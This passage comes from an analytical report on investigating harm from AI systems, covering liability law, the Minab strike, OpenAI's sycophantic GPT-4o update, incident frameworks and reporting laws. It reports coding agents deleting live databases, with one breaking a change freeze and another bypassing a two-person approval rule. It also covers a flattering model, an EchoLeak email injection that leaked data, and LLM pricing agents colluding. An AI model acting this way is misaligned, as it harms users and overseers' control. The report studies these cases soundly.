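More suits followed in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy are suing. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication keeping her alive. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports another plaintiff's allegations that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design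 led to her daughter's death. These are allegations by one side, and a complaint is poor evidence of what caused a death.

If the parents' allegations in the epilepsy case are true, the chatbot did roughly what people use it for by giving a fluent, specific answer. The complaint is that it should not have produced a schedule at all. Someone looking for a malfunction might find an error in the schedule but could miss this larger objection, which would apply even if the schedule looked reasonable.

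Some lawyers claim negligence alongside or instead of a product defect. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in San Francisco alleging negligence by OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a negligence claim, the court judges the company's conduct, such as what it knew and which tests it skipped, whereas in a strict claim for a design defect it judges the product. Evidence from a CAST analysis could be useful for both kinds of claim, because the analyst examines the design and the reasons for the decisions behind it.

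### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union is about to explicitly extend strict liability to software. EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The EU updated the rules in 2024 with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules.

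Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, a step called transposition. The date matters to claimants because they normally can't use an EU directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't simply apply the new rules.

The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it.

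A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is meant for, the effect of other products it may connect to, and its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer's specification does not decide whether the product is defective. The sepsis model could meet every requirement for pre-term infants and still be defective if the developer should have foreseen that hospitals would use it on older children and did nothing about it.

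The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A patient's family would struggle to do that for a trained model, so the directive includes several presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it to
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
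- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies to cases too complex to prove in the usual way. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving the case despite the disclosure, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

The directive covers harm without malfunction, but the presumption about obvious malfunctions makes such harm slightly harder to claim for. A family could rely on that presumption if an automatic insulin pump suddenly delivered ten times the normal dose. If a sepsis model gave a plausible but unsuitable score, the family would instead need the presumption about complexity or evidence that the developer had broken a safety rule.

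The directive also addresses the problem of many hands. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. For example, if a hospital's AI system causes €900,000 of damage and both the model's developer and the seller of the finished system are liable, the claimant can recover the full sum from the seller, which then has to pursue the developer for its share. A careless act by an outsider does not reduce what the companies owe. The analysis can therefore include every relevant contributor without the victim having to collect a share from each.

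Manufacturers keep some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it in some cases. AI developers will probably try to use this defence, since they often cannot predict how a model will behave. But the defence depends on what was knowable in the field, so a developer that merely neglected to test its model should not succeed.

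The directive's largest gap is in the kinds of damage it covers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even without fault, but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from an agent. The families whom Dutch officials falsely accused of benefit fraud would gain little from the directive.

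A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for new legislation in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to revive such rules. In the same article, a Green member argues that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes at home, but an exploding charger is the easy case because everyone can see that it malfunctioned.

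### Why courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions

In transport, Congress has tried to keep the work of learning from accidents separate from decisions about liability. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), no part of an NTSB accident report is admissible in a civil suit for damages over the accident.

The NTSB's regulations apply the bar only to the board's own reports, which contain its analysis and probable cause, and not to the factual reports that its investigators write. Investigators may also testify about facts, but may not give expert opinions. In a suit over the Philadelphia crash, a lawyer could therefore probably use factual records of the parked-car test, but could not show the jury the board's phrase "inadequate integration" and would have to hire an expert to make the same argument.

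The statute does not cover criminal trials either. In 2024, prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver over the deaths while the NTSB was still investigating. Anyone who might face charges has good reason to refuse an interview, as the San Antonio driver did through his lawyer. Nobody can easily measure how much more candid the statute makes other witnesses, because it covers every NTSB investigation, leaving no comparison group.

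The arrangement also favours companies in one respect. A manufacturer can be a party to the investigation and see evidence early, while lawyers and claimants' representatives cannot take part. RAND, a research organisation, warned in a 2000 study of the NTSB that parties who expect to be sued have a conflict of interest.

Even so, the NTSB's experience suggests that investigators can set liability aside as long as somebody else deals with it. Injured people can still sue, and courts can order companies to hand over documents. If a country adopted the bar on using investigation reports in lawsuits for AI accidents but had no working liability law, it would shield companies from the findings and leave victims without an effective way to seek compensation.

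### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed much of a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The opening bombardment relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

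O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike.

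Outsiders cannot check these accounts properly, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders would have little reason to trust an assurance from anyone involved that the software was not at fault, even if it were true.

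If the Pentagon did publish a finding of no fault in the software, the finding's meaning would depend on the specification. If Maven was supposed to recommend sites from the military's records, it may have done so correctly from a wrong record. If it was supposed to flag old records and didn't, it malfunctioned. If nobody had asked for that feature, the requirement was missing, as with the Mars lander. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, which fits the first and third possibilities.

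Such a finding would also be compatible with an error rate accepted in advance. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, so even a hypothetical error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong strikes.

A finding like this has a precedent. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. American military investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators still recommended changing the displays so that officers could see a target's altitude more easily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

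A finding of no fault could matter a great deal to Palantir in an American court. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash at sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. Under that rule, working to specification is a legal defence, and responsibility moves to whoever approved the specification.

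The families in Minab could hardly sue the American government either. The statute that allows people to sue it for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad and claims about combat in wartime. But the law of war requires officers who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Whether the software met its specification would not determine whether this was a crime, but it would help to show what the officers could have known.

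Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries buying AI tools rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, so they don't get them. That puts much of the responsibility on the buyer. But a supplier can also propose a feature that the customer forgot to request. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection.

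David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision to strike the school. If so, that officer could easily become the crumple zone. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that analysts have very little time to review each one. Blaming the officer would be fair if they approved the target without looking at a recent image on the screen, but much less fair if the system gave no date for the image or if the warnings had gone to someone else.

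## Whether the methods carry over to language models and agents

The strike in Minab happened on a known date, and nobody disputes that it did terrible harm. The NTSB's methods and STAMP developed around events like that. After an aircraft crashes or a reactor bursts, investigators compare what the equipment did with its requirements. A chatbot that encourages someone's bad ideas for several months may do harm without any such event. The user may not feel harmed, the company may call the replies supportive, and there may be no written standard for how much encouragement is too much.

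This is a bigger problem for the NTSB's approach than for STAMP. The NTSB needs an accident to investigate, whereas an analyst using STAMP begins with a list of losses to prevent and can put almost anything on it. Both methods still need some account of what the system was supposed to do. OpenAI has published enough about one withdrawn ChatGPT update to show how far the two methods apply to a language model.

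### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern whether a response is correct or safe, and others whether users like it, so the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data.

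OpenAI wrote that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have made the model sycophantic. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that an honest answer normally scores 1.0 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces the gap by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, and any two leave it ahead by 0.2. With all three, the gap is

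1.0 − (3 × 0.4) = −0.2,

and the training now favours flattery. Developers could look for such effects by testing every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each change. Three changes give 8 versions of the model, and ten give 1,024.

But OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, so the interaction does not explain why nobody stopped the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, yet OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong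 decision.

The company watched early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the parts worked as designed. The new reward signal reflected what users liked, the evaluations measured what they were designed to measure, and the A/B test correctly showed that people enjoyed the model. But OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The finished model was sycophantic, so the model as a whole malfunctioned.

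The OpenAI case resembles Mars Polar Lander. In both, nobody had carried a high-level requirement into the tests that decided whether the product was ready. But engineers could find the lander's mistake in its software, while OpenAI offered only an early assessment of what "may" have gone wrong in training.

A CAST analyst could still explain the release fairly well. The people who approved it had plenty of feedback on whether users liked the model but hardly any on whether it was good for them. The testers had a useful warning but no authority to stop the launch. OpenAI's planned changes fit this explanation. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and sometimes invite users to try a model early and give feedback.

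In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, found that account thin but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. That praise is fair, but OpenAI was investigating itself. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed, or how badly. The methods are therefore much better for explaining a faulty release than for measuring the harm that followed.

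### A framework for incidents involving agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands on a computer. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed a way to investigate harm from such systems, borrowing from Leveson and from HFACS, the scheme that sorts human and organisational causes into fixed categories.

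System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools). The GPT-4o update is one of the paper's examples.

Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent. The user's request may be vague, a tool may give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain false information.

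Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in how an agent handled a task, without claiming that agents think as people do. They divide these into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. For example, a coding agent asked to add subscription payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscribers must be charged every month, choose a needlessly risky payment form, or forget to handle errors.

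These categories can overlap. A badly chosen reward could count as a system factor, because it is part of the agent, or as a contextual factor, because it expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps to find a fix. This suits an investigation but would make counts from different investigators hard to compare.

### The deleted course database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help set up a second website. He wanted the two sites to share some infrastructure to save money. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes this as his first mistake. The agent had advised against sharing, according to Tom's Hardware.

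Both sites relied on Terraform, a program that can create or destroy an entire cloud setup. Its "plan" command lists the changes it would make, so that a person can check them before the "apply" command makes them. Grigorev wrote that he let Claude Code run both commands and did not review the plan himself. Readers quoted this passage in a forum thread posted by dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*.

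Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the live site instead of duplicates, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data within about a day.

The permissions worked as Grigorev had set them up, and Terraform carried out the commands it received. Whether the agent malfunctioned is harder to judge, because it depends on what its task was. If it was supposed to remove only duplicates, it malfunctioned, because it removed the originals. But it may have worked to specification if it was supposed to clean up using the information on that laptop.

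The table applies the framework to this incident. The codings and repairs are illustrative.

| Category | What may have contributed | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The agent's software let it run a command that destroyed a live database | Make a person confirm any deletion of live data |
| Contextual factors | The sites shared infrastructure; the laptop was set up wrongly; the agent could delete the backups | Separate the sites and keep a backup out of the agent's reach |
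| Cognitive errors | The agent treated the live site as a duplicate and applied the plan without questioning it | Train or instruct the agent to check what a plan will destroy |

A database can record the incident without settling which of these mattered most. In *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), the OECD's monitor linked the harm to the use of the AI system and to missing safeguards such as manual review.

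### Whether "cognitive error" is another name for the failed part

Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as flaws or breakdowns in an agent's function and place them closest to the incident, where accident reports have traditionally put the pilot or driver. If an incident database kept only one row of the table above, that row would probably be "the agent misunderstood". Grigorev might then switch to another agent without moving his backups.

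The paper guards against this by stating that cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors. An analyst using STAMP would call the same mistake a wrong process model and then ask why no feedback had corrected it. An investigator who fills in all three of the framework's categories should reach the same question. Databases could require all three by rejecting any record of a cognitive error that doesn't also address the other two categories.

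A cognitive error also differs from a malfunction. Ezell and colleagues judge the agent against the intended task, which may not be written down. An agent can therefore make a cognitive error by misreading a vague request without departing from any specification. Another of their examples is an agent that manipulates a shopper into buying a product instead of finding one that meets the shopper's needs. If the shop designed it to do that, the agent does what the shop intended but not what the shopper intended, so an investigator has to specify whose intention to judge it against.

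Cognitive errors can also be the hardest of the three to establish. The paper's worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had not filtered out the instructions, but not whether the model had failed to recognise them as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. A model's written reasoning can help with such questions, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

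In another case, a cloud provider made a useful repair without changing the agent. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the provider, Railway, also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions, according to Tom's Hardware. A delay protects customers whether an agent or an engineer makes this mistake.

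### Faults in the software and faults in the arrangement

Looking for failed parts is still worthwhile in agents because they contain a lot of ordinary software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 agentic systems. The researchers classified the faults, their symptoms and their root causes, then searched for combinations that occur often. For example, if 400 of 500 faults of one type had the same cause, an engineer who saw that type again would check for that cause first.

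A collection of documented faults leaves out harms where nobody identified a fault. For example, it would include a Terraform bug but probably not Grigorev's decision to let an agent approve its own plan.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started from incidents instead. They picked out 979 records that might involve agents from 3,754 in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, the other large public repository. Removing duplicates and unsuitable cases left 695, in which they found 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and the people who used or encountered them.

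They also recorded how much each system did between moments when a person was involved. All 12 kinds of breakdown occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. At high autonomy, people sometimes learned of an action too late to undo it, and some of those harmed had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how it is deployed. In Grigorev's case, the mistaken plan would have been a near miss if he had read it before the agent applied it.

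This supports STAMP's central claim that safety depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on the parts themselves. A human approval step may still not be enough because, as Wang and colleagues note, people who check automated recommendations can become as complacent as drivers.

Two of their other examples fit less well with the idea that nothing malfunctioned. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent broke an explicit instruction by deleting a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's high-level access. That access may have worked as configured, but the agent bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

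The study has better evidence of reliability than most incident taxonomies. Two researchers independently decided whether to include each of 50 candidates, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure covers inclusion, not the choice among the 12 kinds. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about

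2,775 × (23 ÷ 280) ≈ 228

incidents, or a quarter of the true total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of breakdowns looks more dependable than any count based on it.

### Trials of STPA on AI

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA, the method for finding hazards in advance, works for AI. Their cases were the sepsis warning for pre-term infants, the automatic insulin system and the image generators for storyboards. The lead author did each analysis using published work, meetings with developers and, for the image generators, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The three analyses produced nine control diagrams in all.

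In the sepsis case, the analysis listed five hazards and nine unsafe control actions for data collection and processing alone, and another twelve unsafe control actions for model development. One hazard was that the training data might include information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test when they suspect sepsis, a model could score well by learning that infants who have had the test are often ill. But the hospital wants a warning before anyone suspects sepsis. The test would not have been ordered at that point, so the system could be of little use even if every part met its accuracy target.

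The analysis also covered the possibility that a clinician might trust a warning too much or misread it. An audit of the model's accuracy would miss this danger, because it depends on both an imperfect warning and how the clinician acts on it. At the time, the hospital was running the model only in the background for research, so the analysis identified hazards rather than actual incidents.

Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps of STPA but changed how analysts carry them out. They added privacy, creativity and diversity to the losses analysts consider. They drew the system's boundary around the work of developing and using a model, since developers control the data and design but have little control over what the model learns. Analysts can therefore examine the decisions people made, which partly answers Kroll and colleagues' worry that a trained model may contain no faulty instruction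 to find.

The control diagrams also had to allow parts to change roles. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors can ignore it, but a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. In the last step, where analysts ask how an unsafe action could happen, the researchers added a possible cause, which is that changes to the AI itself, such as retraining or wider use, outpace the safeguards. The GPT-4o update is a good example.

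This process does not resolve people's disagreements about harm. The researchers' guide illustrates the method with COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The guide's list of losses includes both "loss of justice" and damage to the reputation of the company that made the tool, and someone still has to decide which matters more. Writing the list first at least lets other people see what the analysts left out and object.

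The trial shows that a skilled person can apply STPA to AI, but not that doing so prevents harm. The team did not have several analysts study the same case independently, and acknowledges that an analyst's values affect the result. None of the systems was an agent as the term is now used. The researchers also warn that a diagram of commands and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly, which could be a serious gap when analyzing chatbots.

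Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, an arrangement for which other researchers had already sketched a safety argument. His analysis found further causes of harm in the technology, people, organisations and day-to-day operations. Some involved processes that ran as designed but in circumstances their designers had not foreseen, such as a conflict between safety and a deadline.

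This comparison favoured STPA, because the earlier researchers had not meant their sketch to be complete. Mylius acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with its developers' help. If a company has already applied STPA to its system, investigators using CAST after an incident could start from its control diagrams.

### When each agent works and the combination does harm

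Several AI agents can do harm together even if each one does what its owner wants. Good measurements of this are scarce for language models, but they exist for an older kind of software, the automatic pricing algorithms that German petrol stations began to use around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28% when both adopted an algorithm but did not change when only one did.

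Suppose each station had been earning 8 cents a litre. A 28% rise in that margin adds about 2.2 cents, so a driver who buys 50 litres pays about €1.12 more. No driver would report that as an incident, but a million such purchases would cost drivers an extra €1.12 million.

An investigator who examined either station's software might find nothing wrong, because an algorithm that raises its owner's profits is doing its job. The failed-part approach is therefore of little use here. STAMP works better because an analyst can state the constraint that prices should stay competitive and then ask who enforces it. Neither station controls the other's algorithm, so the analyst has to ask whether a body above them both, a competition authority, receives the price data it would need to enforce the constraint.

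Language models can produce a similar result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on these models set prices in simulated markets. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Because the markets were simulated, the study shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

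### Harms with no single event

Milder sycophancy in chatbots has no clear start or end, unlike the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Across that many people, an effect too small to see in any one person's life could still do a great deal of harm.

Suppose that in an ordinary month 20 of every 10,000 users make a rash decision that they come to regret badly, and that a more flattering model raises this to 22. Among 100 million users, that is 20,000 extra bad decisions a month. But an investigator who studied one of them could not say whether the model was to blame, because 20 of every 22 would have happened anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in any given case is

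2 ÷ 22 = 9%.

Comparing large groups of users would work better, but by the standard formula, a company would need about 820,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 22. A small A/B test would probably miss that rise even if the company were measuring regret. OpenAI's tests measured approval, preferences and patterns of use.

Smaller experiments can detect larger effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more.

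A company could learn more by releasing an update to randomly chosen users first and following both them and the remaining users for several months. It would have to decide in advance which harms to look for, and it could not see many of them, such as a damaged friendship or a missed dose of medicine.

Population data can show that a harm exists and roughly how large it is, but usually not how it came about. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned from users' outcomes that the company had added a reward signal for thumbs-up clicks. Similarly, Assad and colleagues did not know which of the German petrol stations had adopted pricing algorithms, and had to infer it from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour, such as how often they changed their prices. An investigator with the power to demand records could have asked the stations directly.

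## What reports must contain and who could investigate

Even an investigator who can demand records usually needs someone to report the harm first. What a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident.

### What triggers a duty to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. To count as serious under the Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" must lead, whether directly or not, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

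The word "or" suggests that a malfunction is not necessary, but the Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a function not performing as intended or a system falling short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. Neither description fits a system that performs exactly as planned, so harm caused by such a system would not be reportable.

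The Commission's examples are broader than its definitions. It lists misclassifications as incidents and makes no exception for errors within an accepted rate. It also treats as reportable a system that uses a stand-in for household income to decide where to cut electricity, so that poor areas lose power most often, and one that ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that tracks a neighbourhood's ethnicity. Both systems could be working as designed. They resemble the American healthcare model that used costs as a measure of illness. The Commission could remove the contradiction by dropping the word "deviation" and keeping the examples.

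Other parts of the draft would exclude many of the cases discussed here. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and on a large scale, so handcuffing one student would probably not qualify. The draft also excludes harm from unexpected errors by a system's users. A company could argue that this covers Kenwood, where the principal did not know that reviewers had cancelled the alert. EU law on medical devices deals with this better, because its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes inadequate information from the manufacturer and user errors that result from a device's ergonomic features. If doctors misread a sepsis warning because of a confusing display, that would be an incident even if the software had calculated the risk correctly.

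California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced "frontier" models, does not mention malfunction at all. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
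- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last of these requires no harm, so some near misses and hazards are reportable. But the law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Harm without malfunction qualifies in principle, but Starbucks' scheduling software and the healthcare model would fall far outside the law's scope. New York's RAISE Act originally set its own thresholds, including 100 deaths or serious injuries, but as amended in 2026 it uses California's definition.

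| Law | Does something have to malfunction? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Unclear, because the Commission's draft definitions and examples conflict | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
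| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours, according to the governor's office when she signed the act in December 2025 |

### When the European duty begins

The Commission has not settled its definitions. It released the draft guidance and a draft form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the drafts, and no final version appears to have followed.

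The starting date is also uncertain. A few days before Article 73 was due to apply on 2 August 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, so providers of high-risk systems have a duty to report before the rules that identify those systems take effect.

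Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as already binding for AI in some regulated products. But under another amended article, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the classification rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. On this reading, the provider of a hiring system on sale today doesn't have to report anything now, and may never have to if the design stays the same. Providers of systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The narrower reading seems stronger, but a court could disagree.

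Several industries are outside Article 73 whatever the date. Cars and aircraft have their own rules, so a BlueCruise crash in Germany would not be reportable under Article 73. For medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance lists machinery as covered, but the 2026 regulation moved machinery to the group with its own rules and obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements that apply by August 2028.

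Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

### How the forms ask about cause

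A form can discourage reports of harm that occurred without a malfunction, even when the law requires them. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), asks providers to describe "what went wrong with the system (if applicable)", the effects and the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues omit "(if applicable)" when they quote the question, but those words let a provider report a death and answer that nothing went wrong with the system. The form also states that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed. Even so, an engineer who believes the system worked may read the question and decide that no report is necessary.

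If a provider later decides that an incident was not reportable, it must explain why on the form. These explanations could be especially useful, because an authority that received 40 answers such as "the system performed as intended" would have a list of possible harms without malfunction.

The OECD's form has 29 criteria, and reporters give more information about causes from the start. They state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. According to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, they can also indicate whether the incident involved one model or several interacting ones. That question would suit the German petrol stations, where margins rose only when both competitors used an algorithm. But when the OECD invites details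 about the data, model or system, it asks about failures.

Researchers at CSET have proposed that a mandatory form record the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. They also propose collecting reports of near misses and technical documents such as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. Those documents could help an investigator establish the specification, but most victims and users would not have them.

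Sidhu and colleagues offer their own template. They ask reporters to state what the system did or failed to do, describe its observable behaviour and "avoid causal explanations". In a later part, reporters list suspected contributing factors, which can include the organisation and its policies. Someone reporting the healthcare model could describe the harm accurately, without calling it a failure, by writing that the model ranked patients by predicted cost and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

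However, their template defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned "to normal functioning". The healthcare model was functioning normally all along. It would be better to record when the harm stopped, if it has.

| Form | Question, in summary | Does it presuppose a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | What went wrong with the system, if applicable? | Yes, though the reporter can answer "nothing" |
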